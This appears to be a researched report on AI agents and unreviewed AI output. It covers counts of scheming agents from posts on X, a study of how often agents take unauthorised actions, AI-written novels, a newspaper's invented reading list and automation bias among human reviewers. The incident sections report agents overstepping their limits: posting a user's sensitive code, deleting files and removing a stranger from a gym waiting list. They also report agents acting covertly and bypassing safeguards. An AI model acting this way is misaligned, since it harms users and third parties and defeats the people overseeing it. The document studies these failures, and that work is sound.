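In a less dramatic failure, an agent told to check email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when the task was finished. The researchers first told it to keep track of its replies, and finally restricted it to unread mail.

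Shapira and colleagues set out in *Agents of Chaos* to prove that such failures exist. One example is enough for that, but the study can't show how common the failures are. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people communicate with an agent directly. The study is therefore a harsh test of OpenClaw as its makers intend it to be used, but a fair test of an agent that handles a public email address, because anyone can write to that address.

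### Counting the incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London produced the most widely quoted count of misbehaving agents. They found 698 incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, all from posts on the social network X. They studied scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the developer or user wants. But they also counted behaviour that was only covert or only in conflict with someone's wishes, so an agent that openly disobeyed could qualify.

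The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI together with a word for scheming or an expression of shock, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded nearly 95% of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 out of nine. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least five, which meant there was clear evidence of the behaviour and no ordinary explanation was more plausible. After they merged reports of the same event, 698 incidents remained.

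About three quarters of these incidents (516) scored five, the lowest qualifying score, which still allowed for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only 30 scored seven or more. The attack on Shambaugh was the only one to score eight, and none scored nine. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts, where Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scores are therefore about as reliable as an expert's reading of a screenshot, but they can't establish what happened on someone's computer.

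Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think this may reflect more misbehaviour or wider use of agents, but they accept that people may also have become more willing to post good evidence. The last month included the incident with Yue's inbox and the attack on Shambaugh, two popular stories that probably prompted other users to share their own.

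The centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with British government backing. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and over 1,600 since the start of the year. That puts June well below February and March, so the count has not risen every month. In one case, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to get its user a place. It later apologised but could not restore the stranger's position.

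The observatory considers its figures an underestimate, because an incident enters the count only if somebody notices it, recognises it as significant and posts about it on X. Most of the posts in 2026 came from software developers, so a shop whose agent misleads a customer would be unlikely to appear. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed properly in the same months, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

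### How often agents overstep in tests

Zhang and colleagues, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, measured how often agents did something their users had not authorised. They gave agents 286 tasks in a simulated environment, and the agents did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The study tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, each with two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software. The rates for the 24 combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

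Zhang and colleagues based their tasks on 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority, so the tasks were not a sample of ordinary work. The cases came from social media, news reports, research and legal documents. The researchers rebuilt each case as a task, then made 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. In one task, the user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

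Every task therefore included a kind of situation in which some agent had already overstepped, which would tend to make the rate higher than in everyday use. Other features of the study would tend to make it lower. The researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had specified in advance for each task, and the tasks had a five-minute limit, so the study did not cover long sessions like Yue's. The result does not mean that agents overstep in a fifth of the tasks people give them.

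Zhang and colleagues also deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so an agent could delete files it had no authority to delete. The 19.2% is therefore the rate at which instructions failed when no technical restriction enforced them, which makes it useful evidence about rules that exist only in a prompt.

The comparisons within the study are more informative than the overall rate because each compares results from the same kinds of tasks.

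| Comparison | Share of runs in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Overstepping would / would not cause direct harm | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious injection / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Agent did / did not ask the user before finishing | 14.0% / 21.6% |

The first two differences are small enough to be chance. More reasoning did not make agents follow their instructions, and the study found no evidence that higher stakes did. A company can't assume that an agent that cleans up too much when the stakes are low will be careful when they are high.

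With all four models, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious injections did. SmarterArticles gives vague or conflicting instructions as examples of such pressures. Agents still need protection against hostile email, but it would not have helped Yue or Pike, whose cases involved no attacker.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped less often. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the type of task. This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, since agents may ask more readily in tasks where the limits are obvious. Agents asked in only 31.8% of runs overall. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%.

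The agents put their questions to a simulated user, which always replied and was instructed to refuse any forbidden action they proposed. Few employees could be that reliable over a long day. Agents still overstepped in 14% of the runs in which they had asked, no doubt partly because a question about one step doesn't cover the next. Letting the agent decide when to ask is therefore a weak form of human review. If an action must never happen without approval, the software has to block it until the right person approves it.

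## Novels that no person has read before publication

A novel reaches only people who choose it, unlike the emails that the AI Village's agents sent to charities that had not asked for them. Reading an 80,000-word novel takes more than five hours at 250 words a minute, so a producer who skips the reading saves far more time per item than a kitchenware shop that doesn't read its email replies before sending them.

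Dzieza (2022), in *The Great Fiction of AI*, described how authors worked when AI tools for fiction were new. Jennifer Lepp sold detective stories about a Florida witch through Amazon's Kindle store and gave herself 49 days to write and edit each one. When she heard of Sudowrite, an AI tool meant to overcome writer's block, she begged its developers for early access. Lepp edited her own books, so at least one person had read each of them, but programs can now produce a whole novel without anyone reading it.

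### From a premise to a finished file

The AI company Nous Research published one such program, Autonovel, on GitHub. According to spokes-wiki's *autonovel*, the program works in four phases. It starts with a seed, a short idea for a story, from which a language model writes notes on the invented world, a list of characters, an outline and a description of the narrator's voice. The model also starts a "canon", a record of facts that the chapters must not contradict. A model scores this material, and the program revises it until the score exceeds 7.5.

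The program then drafts the chapters in order. It keeps a chapter that scores above 6.0 and tries again if the score is lower. The threshold is looser here because the aim is to finish a rough draft before polishing it. SourcePulse's *autonovel by NousResearch* adds that changes to the chapters carry over to the notes, and vice versa. If chapter eight gives the heroine a brother, for example, the register of characters must include him before the model drafts chapter nine.

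During revision, a model looks for weaknesses and cuts text, a simulated panel of readers reacts, and the model rewrites the chapter from a brief. This cycle repeats until the scores level off. Claude Opus then reviews the whole manuscript as both a critic and a professor of fiction until no major complaints remain. Finally, the program typesets the book, generates a cover, and makes an ebook, an audiobook and a web page.

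Autonovel's first novel, *The Second Son of the House of Bells*, has 19 chapters and 79,456 words. It went through six automated revision cycles and six rounds with Opus, and was published under the name "Claude Hermes". Someone at Nous Research may have read it before publication, but none of Autonovel's four phases pauses for human review. Uploading a novel to a bookshop is a separate step, and whoever does it can do so without reading the book.

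Novel-writing programs can include human review, so leaving it out is the designer's choice. SourcePulse's *inkos by Narcooo* describes InkOS, a similar program that divides the work among five agents, including an auditor and a reviser, and also has points at which a person reviews the text.

All these programs depend heavily on their notes, because a model drafting chapter twenty may lack the one sentence in chapter three that matters. *Narrative World Model* (2026) compares several ways of finding that sentence. Each system selected evidence from long fiction, and Claude Opus 4.8 used it to answer 176 questions. Given the right chapter, the model answered all of them correctly. With ordinary retrieval, which fetches passages that resemble the question, it answered 17.6% correctly. The researchers' own system, a structured record of the story, raised this to 89.8%. The main systems ranked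 the same when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered instead. The model could evidently understand the passages, so most of its mistakes came from not having the right one.

### What the automatic critic checks

Autonovel scans its text with fixed rules to find banned words, clichés and sentences that state a feeling instead of showing it. The scan applies these rules consistently, but it can't determine whether a cliché suits the character who says it. Autonovel therefore also uses a language model to evaluate the quality of the prose and how well it matches the intended voice.

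*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared an automatic judge's scores with those of human readers on 15 complete stories. The automatic scores averaged 5.71 points higher on a 100-point scale. The correlation between the two was moderate, at 0.55 (1 would mean identical rankings), and only 0.38 for style and creativity. The judge did rank the three writing systems in the same order as the human readers, so it may be more useful for choosing between programs than for deciding whether a particular chapter is good enough. The readers also differed from one another by an average of 9 points on style, so no threshold would satisfy everyone.

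Another weakness of Autonovel is that Anthropic's models do the writing, the scoring and the final review. Different models can make the same mistake, as the three systems did when they gave a cancer patient the same unsuitable advice about blood tests. Models from one family seem at least as likely to share mistakes.

Neither of autonovel's checks, as SourcePulse describes them, compares the text with books already on sale. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for self-published novels on Amazon in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They looked for rare expressions, meaning sequences of at least five words that occur in at most five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. These expressions covered an average of 45.0% of the words in the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text. The figure was 37.7% for the top 50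 with no detected AI text, and 19.1% for 200 novels that had won or contended for literary prizes.

One of the rare expressions was "The question circled his mind like a vulture". The measure adds up short matches like this from many books, so a high figure doesn't prove that a novel copied any particular book. But a publisher with the same index could search for longer matches, and would find many that a human editor would miss, since no editor has read more than a tiny fraction of all books.

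Software is less suited to spotting defamation. A program can compare the names in a manuscript with a list of public figures, but many characters share a name with somebody by coincidence. An author can also change the name and leave the person recognisable by their job, town and divorce. A human reader would notice only if they knew the person, so a single editor also offers limited protection. The editor can at least ask the author where a character came from, but there may be nobody to ask about a machine-written novel.

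### Contradictions in long stories

Contradictions are the fault that researchers have measured best. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini then extracted passages likely to conflict, compared them in pairs, and quoted both sides of each contradiction it reported. To compare stories of different lengths, the researchers calculated

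error density = number of contradictions / (number of words / 10,000)

and averaged it over each model's stories. GPT-5 with reasoning had an error density of 0.113, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.305 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.520. If these rates held for a novel of 80,000 words, it would contain roughly one, two and four contradictions respectively. Those models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. The estimate could also be too low, because a novel has many more earlier facts to contradict than a short story does.

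On average, a contradiction about geography was 31% of the story's length away from the fact it contradicted, or about nine pages in a 9,000-word story. In an 80,000-word novel, the same proportion would be about 80 pages. The results provide little evidence of how well the checker would find two conflicting sentences 200 pages apart.

Li and colleagues tested the checker on 200 stories in which a model had planted 1,000 errors. It found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists looked for the same errors and found an average of 13.9% of them. They did worst on factual details such as names, numbers and eye colour, where they caught about 7%.

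The writers had little chance to do better. Each was paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. Even at ten hours a day, they had six minutes per story, enough to read about 1,500 words at a normal pace. If the stories were anywhere near the usual length for this benchmark, the writers must have skimmed them. The result is poor evidence of what a careful editor would catch, but it is a fair warning to producers who hope to buy review cheaply. A program would probably catch simple contradictions better than a person paid at that rate.

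A program might also direct a human reader to the riskiest pages. A language model picks each new piece of text from a list of candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the entropy of that choice is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Entropy is low when one candidate is nearly certain and high when several are about equally likely. In two Qwen models, entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with contradictions than in the text as a whole. The difference is too small to rely on alone, but it could help decide which chapters to read first.

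A checker may also flag something the author intended. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't distinguish an error from a surprise ending or a fact held back on purpose. A program that removed every contradiction from a detective story would also remove a suspect's false alibi.

Models already tend to explain too much. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did well on tests of clarity and local consistency but scored below 8% on a test of whether a mystery stays unresolved. The researchers' own model, trained for fiction, scored 32.2%. They suspect that training a model to be a helpful assistant teaches it to answer questions promptly, which weakens a thriller.

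### Blind comparisons with human writers

Ordinary readers now rate machine-written short stories and excerpts as highly as human ones, or higher. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University took three stories from established literary journals and had ChatGPT write three on similar themes. In the experiment on quality, 1,682 adults each read one of the six. According to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it*, readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing. But they rated a story higher if they believed a person had written it, whoever the real author was.

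In two more experiments, 905 adults read one story of each kind and guessed which was which. LiFO's *Έρευνα* reports that about 40% guessed correctly in one experiment and 52% in the other, where guessing at random would give 50%. Familiarity with literature hardly helped, while experience with AI systems helped slightly. Six stories are a small sample of fiction, and different human stories might have changed the ratings.

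Expert readers were harder to please until researchers trained the models differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading American writing programmes, as well as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 28 readers with the same kind of writing training and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them.

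When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds of choosing the AI excerpt for quality were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one. General readers already leaned towards the AI. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After fine-tuning, trained readers chose the AI excerpt for quality in about 58% of comparisons and general readers in about 70%. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

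*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal, apparently from much the same experiment. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI text in 62% afterwards. In interviews, some of the experts were shaken to learn which excerpts they had preferred. The result depends a good deal on who the readers are and which texts they compare. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) examines four collections of judgements, and in two of them literary critics preferred AI stories only 13% of the time and expert evaluators only 2%. All these experiments used models that are now old.

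No similar blind test has compared whole machine-written novels with human ones. For *MultiGhostBench* (2026), volunteers rated five passages from each of a set of generated books. The books scored 4.45 for coherence and 3.73 for engagement, apparently out of five, but readers can't tell from five passages whether a book's plot goes anywhere. *AutoFiction*, a research platform with 41 AI-generated books, comes closer to testing whole novels because it collects reviews, comments on individual paragraphs and reading times from people who read through them. Its first readers found interesting descriptions and concepts in the books but also had criticisms.

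### Coral Hart's 371 novels

People have bought machine-written novels without waiting for such a test. A South African writer who uses the name Coral Hart has published 371 titles since February 2025, many of them romances. That is more than four a week, whereas Lepp needed seven weeks for one. Hart at first generated a paragraph at a time but can now draft a whole book in one sequence, according to the Straits Times interview *370 books in 20 months*.

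Hart defines the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and AI models write the draft. Further AI passes check the draft for weak structure, dropped plot threads and changes in a character's eye colour. A human proofreader then reads the text, removes any "AI tells that have slipped through" and rewrites some passages. It is unclear how much Hart reads herself.

Her novels are therefore not examples of unread books, although people often cite them that way. Even at her pace, one person could read every new title in full in about 17 hours a week, if a typical title had 60,000 words. But a proofreader who looks for signs of AI may pay little attention to whether a character resembles a living person.

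iAfrica's *South African Author Says She Has Published 370 AI-Assisted Novels* recounts that Hart turned to AI after a publisher cancelled her ghostwriting contracts to replace her with it. Early in 2026, the New York Times put her output at more than 200 novels under 21 pen names and her sales at about 50,000 copies. Hart now estimates that she has sold over a million books and earned more than $1 million this year. She has also trained several hundred people in her method. She mentions her use of AI only where a sales platform requires it.

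Others publish novels the way Hart does, though few on the same scale. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on the full text of 14,419 novels self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. It flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20% of them. These books made up 12.1% of sales around their launch, so on average they sold worse than the rest. Their share of all sales still rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The most successful one earned $643,000 in its first year, before Amazon's commission.

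The true share could be higher. Pangram makes few mistakes on ordinary AI text, but Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found that it flagged only 3% of the excerpts from their fine-tuned models. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, cites an estimate that more than half of the books released on Amazon in 2025 contained some AI text. Detectors can't show whether anyone read a book before it went on sale, so nobody knows how many of these novels were published unread.

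None of the 14,419 novels had a notice saying whether it contained AI text. Amazon's terms require authors to declare such text, according to *Το τεχνητό «χέρι» πάνω στο χειρόγραφο*, an article from the Cypriot outlet Philenews. If authors can meet that requirement by telling Amazon when they upload the file, buyers won't find out unless Amazon tells them. A missing notice therefore doesn't prove that an author broke the rules, but it makes it hard for readers to avoid machine-written novels if they want to.

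### Prompts left in the text

A few published novels contain direct evidence that nobody read them properly. In the third chapter of Lena McDonald's fantasy romance *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, a scene with a fire-wielding dragon breaks off for a chatbot's remark that the passage now matches the style of J. Bree, a real and popular author (Boing Boing, *Authors leaving AI prompts and responses in their novels*, 2025). In K.C. Crowne's *Dark Obsession*, an exit door flies open, and the next lines are "Thought for 13 seconds" and an offer of an "enhanced version" of the passage with more humour.

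Anyone who read either page would probably notice this. The slip doesn't prove the rest of the book went unread, since an author might check a chapter and then paste in one last revision. Crowne said she wrote all her books herself and had recently begun to use AI for "very minor edits". She took full responsibility for the error in the file, as OpenAI asked authors to do in its old publication policy.

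Tangermann's *Readers Annoyed When Fantasy Novel Accidentally Leaves AI Prompt in Published Version* describes how readers posted screenshots of a page from McDonald's novel and left many one-star reviews. The passage is no longer in the book. Readers thus did the reviewer's job after release, and they did it well for this kind of fault, which was obvious, physically harmless, and something the author could correct in the ebook.

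These cases are also a poor guide to how common unread novels are. The evidence in both books could have been found and removed by searching for a few phrases, and a program like autonovel can run that search every time. A producer who runs it may not read the books any more carefully.

### Publishers and the question of who wrote the book

The best-known scandals of 2026 over suspected AI-written novels concern books that people had read before publication. In March, the publisher Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard that had sold about 1,800 copies in Britain. Philenews reported that a detection tool had rated the text 78% AI-generated. Ballard denied the accusation.

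Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born author who lives in Quebec, published his first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*, in August. It follows a young teacher who flees gang violence in Port-au-Prince and tries to reach Canada. Les Éditions du Boréal published it in Canada and Grasset in France. The novel won the Fnac Prize in September and was in contention for the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award, when an anonymous user of X wrote that the AI detector Pangram had found it entirely AI-written. Il Foglio's *Thélyson Orélien is accused of using AI to write his (award-winning) book* (2026) reports that Grasset dismissed the claim as "fake news" and a "conspiracy theory". Orélien said he had always loved writing and had no reason to turn to a machine. He argued that Western software could not analyse a style rooted in his Haitian and Caribbean heritage, and called the campaign against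 him racist.

The Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its list, saying that analyses by several academics and journalists indicated that the text was very largely the product of AI. Boréal first tried to help Orélien gather evidence of his innocence, then collected all the working drafts and had an outside party analyse them. According to news.at's *Verlag*, the analysis found traces of AI, Orélien declined to supply more information, and Boréal ended its work with him in October. The publisher said it would probably never know how much of the book AI had written.

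On November 13, the German publisher Rowohlt dropped a translation it had planned for spring 2027. taz's *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen* gives a detector figure of 94% and reports Orélien's position that he used AI only as an aid. He has also insisted that AI did not write a single sentence. Rowohlt said that undisclosed use of generative AI undermines a book's attribution to its author. It also condemned the racist attacks on Orélien.

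The evidence includes the drafts, so it is stronger than a detector's percentage alone, but it isn't conclusive. Crouzet (2026), a novelist who defends Orélien on this charge, points out in *Demain, on regardera Thélyson Orélien comme un pionnier* that AI markers in a document's metadata could come from a program that only corrected the manuscript. Crouzet also writes that Orélien has admitted to plagiarism, a separate issue.

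Two publishers had accepted the novel, critics had praised it almost unanimously, and a prize jury had chosen it, so a lack of human review can't explain this case. Its German translator, who must have known the text closely, said it was nonsense to think AI could have written such a book. Human review can improve a book and catch its errors without revealing who wrote it. If Orélien did commit plagiarism, all these readers missed that too.

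Undisclosed AI use and lack of human review are separate faults. A person reads Hart's novels before publication, but most carry no notice of AI use. A producer could also label a novel as machine-written and still publish it unread. A disclosure rule would fix only the first fault. A rule requiring someone to read every manuscript would not have affected *C'était ça ou mourir*.

Publishers' current methods do little to establish authorship. Canadian publishers told the press in October that they rely mainly on trust and on a clause in which the author declares that the work contains no AI material. Accused authors must then try to prove that they didn't use AI. According to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens has answered such an accusation about her novel *Wild Horse Country* by pointing to her drafts, handwritten notes and research.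 An author who writes entirely on screen and deletes old versions would have less evidence.

Publishers can still take responsibility for a book in ways that a self-published author with a pen name may not. Hachette stopped selling a novel, and Boréal paid for an investigation of its own author. Someone who finds a false portrait of themselves in a novel from either company can write to the publisher.

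### Who bears the cost of an unread novel

A novel that no person has checked is usually less dangerous to its reader than an unchecked email from a shop, because the reader chose the novel and can put it down. If general readers enjoy machine-written stories as much as the Villanova participants did, many of them will be glad of the extra choice and the low prices. Anyone who wants to require human review of fiction has to explain how it would protect these readers from something worse than bad prose.

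Children's books are an exception because the buyer is often not the reader. Philenews mentions an investigation that found over 500 children's titles with signs of AI generation, 198 of which Amazon withdrew. A parent who reads a book aloud partly fills the reviewer's role, but only after buying it, and older children read alone.

Novels published without review can also harm people who had no say in publishing them, such as a living person who resembles a fictional murderer or an author whose name is used to sell someone else's work. In 2023, the writer Jane Friedman found about a dozen books on Amazon that carried her name but that she had not written.

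Rival authors may lose income. In a survey in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% of 258 published British novelists said that AI had already reduced their earnings, in some cases because they had lost other work that supports their novels. Sales data are more convincing, since people who feel threatened may be more likely to answer such a survey. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books over a fixed period around their launch. Among books that sold at least one copy, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genre groups. For novels with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of the eight. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the group AI reached latest and least, where these novels earned 35% more.

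This pattern fits the idea that machine-written books crowd out the others, although genres differ in many ways and revenue had risen in 2024 before it fell. The cause would be the number of books, though, not the lack of review. Hart's proofread romances compete with other romances just as much as unread ones would. Compulsory review would help rival authors only by slowing production, and a few hours of review per book would not slow it much.

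Machine-written novels damage readers' trust mainly when sellers hide how they were written. Readers value a story more when they think a person wrote it, so a seller gains by not saying whether one did. Honest authors then fall under suspicion. The agents of the crime writer Jerry Falade withdrew his novel from sale to publishers, despite an offer of over two million dollars, because they could not certify that AI had not written it. Falade denies using AI and says that Black authors face closer scrutiny. Labels showing whether AI wrote a book would reduce this suspicion more than proofreaders would, if people believed the labels.

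Human review is most useful for catching the rarer faults that harm someone other than the buyer or seller, and it takes little time per buyer when a book is popular. Reading *The Second Son of the House of Bells* once takes about 5 hours and 20 minutes. With 1,000 buyers, that is 19 seconds each, less than the minute an employee might spend on one customer's email, but with ten buyers it is half an hour each. Most novels with substantial AI text sell very few copies, so their producers have little reason to pay someone to read them.

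A producer could instead search every title automatically for real names, long matches with existing books and leftover prompts, and have a person read the titles that begin to sell. The first buyers would get books with uncorrected plot holes, which do little harm, but a real person could still be defamed if the search failed to identify them.

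## A newspaper's list of invented books, and why reviewers miss errors

More people normally read a newspaper article before publication than read a self-published novel. But on May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list made up mostly of books that did not exist. The list was part of "Heat Index", a 64-page summer guide that also ran in the Philadelphia Inquirer.

### Fifteen books, ten of them invented

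The list recommended 15 books, each attributed to a different real author. CBS News' *"Summer reading list" with AI-generated titles of books that don't exist* counts ten as false, including *Tidewater Dreams*, a climate novel supposedly by Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, supposedly by Andy Weir. The five real books came last and were not new; one of them, *Bonjour Tristesse*, dates from 1954. Hershberger (2025), in *Newspapers Run Fake Summer Reading List*, found no publication records for nine of the books. The counts may differ because one of the false titles matches a real book by a different author.

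Nothing in the descriptions showed which books were invented, but a search for each title would have. At a minute per title, someone could have checked the whole list in 15 minutes.

Other pages had similar faults. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, looked into an article on hammocks that quoted Mark Ellison of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison exists, but he runs his own company in the area and had never spoken to the writer. Another article quoted a food anthropologist at Cornell University who does not work there and seems not to exist.

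### How the list reached print

Marco Buscaglia, a Chicago freelancer, put the material together in February for King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers. He asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and did not check them. Buscaglia knew how to check a text, since his day job involved editing and proofreading for AT&T. He did his freelance work late at night and had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words.

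Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that King Features took his first draft without substantive changes. The company had a strict policy against using AI to create content, but such a policy does little if nobody checks for violations. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reported that it was unclear who at the company was responsible for editing him.

At the Sun-Times, the circulation department bought the section to save money. Melissa Bell, who heads Chicago Public Media, the paper's non-profit owner, wrote that the department trusted King Features to meet her organisation's editorial standards, sent no pages to the editors, and put the section out under a Sun-Times banner (quoted in Mariotti, *Why Did No One at the Chicago Sun-Times Read a Fake, AI-Created ...*). A company spokesman explained in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed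 by Chicago Sun-Times*, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this". The Philadelphia Inquirer's newsroom had no part in the section either, according to the paper's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025), although the newspaper's name was on the cover.

King Features thus relied on its freelancer to obey the ban, and the newspapers relied on King Features to edit. Their trust was understandable, since the Inquirer had bought comics and puzzles from the company for more than 40 years. Apparently nobody had looked up the titles, although the number of organisations handling the list made it seem well protected.

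Additional reviewers help only if they actually check. If three people each independently catch a third of the errors, (2/3)³, or about 30%, get through. If each skims because two others are also responsible, nearly all the errors may get through.

A book blogger, Tina TBR, pointed out the fake titles on Instagram on Monday evening, four days after the Inquirer printed them. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that when Bell first saw a photograph of the list the next morning, she thought the photograph itself was an AI-generated joke.

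### What the Sun-Times changed

Bell published a long apology on May 29, in which she blamed five human mistakes, including her own quick approval of the deal with King Features. Belshaw quotes her in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* as accepting that AI had played a part but stressing that people had submitted, distributed and printed the stories.

The newspaper removed the section from its electronic edition and did not charge subscribers for the issue. Under its new rules, content it buys must state clearly where it comes from, must not look like the newsroom's own work, and must go through a new Standards team that includes newsroom editors. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia.

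The first two rules help readers judge whom to trust, and the third adds a check that had been missing. That check will take editors' time, and the paper had just cut its editorial staff by 20%, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025). Whether the check catches errors also depends on how editors read the pages. An editor who reads the description of *Tidewater Dreams* only for style and spelling will not discover that the book doesn't exist.

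### Automation bias

Nobody seems to have reviewed the reading list at all. But people who do review a machine's output also miss errors. The primary care physicians missed two thirds of the planted errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

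Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust an AI assistant that gives bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth measured how much participants relied on the model after this experience.

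When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in that case, meaning that participants could not tell which model was reliable unless they were shown the answers.

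Someone who approves email replies is usually in the second situation, since customers seldom complain about false reassurance.

The experiment may overstate the danger for email. Its questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. The model could also answer objections, which a draft can't do, and this made it more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. But the experiment may understate the danger in another respect, because participants committed to an answer before they talked to the model, whereas a reviewer normally sees the draft first.

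People also make the mistake of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared students at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task in which they could change their answers after receiving advice. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, but both rejected correct advice significantly more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so a catch rate measured in one workplace may not apply to another.

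Even a small amount of extra work can discourage corrections. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people carbon dioxide emissions figures to check, telling them that an AI system had extracted the figures from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor.

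An email program creates the same imbalance if it has a one-click Send button and a slow editing window, because a reviewer can approve a bad draft in a second but needs minutes to fix it.

### Approval fatigue

The number of permission requests poses a related problem. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people who use AI agents tested a tool for controlling what agents may do. Before the test, only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. The new tool let them approve a type of action within set limits. They gave limited permissions in 46.3% of cases with it, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary requests.

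Sixteen people is a small sample, and they reported their own reading habits. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of approval requests in one session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the user was approving. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

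Fatigue also makes the record of approvals misleading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a long run of approvals may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust. If an employee approved the last thousand replies but stopped reading after the first hundred, a manager who sees only the approvals might conclude that the system no longer needs a reviewer.

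### Loss of skill and the irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem with automated factories and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they understand well and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but operators who rarely do the job by hand get out of practice. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

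Some of the clearest numbers on loss of skill come from a medical study. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

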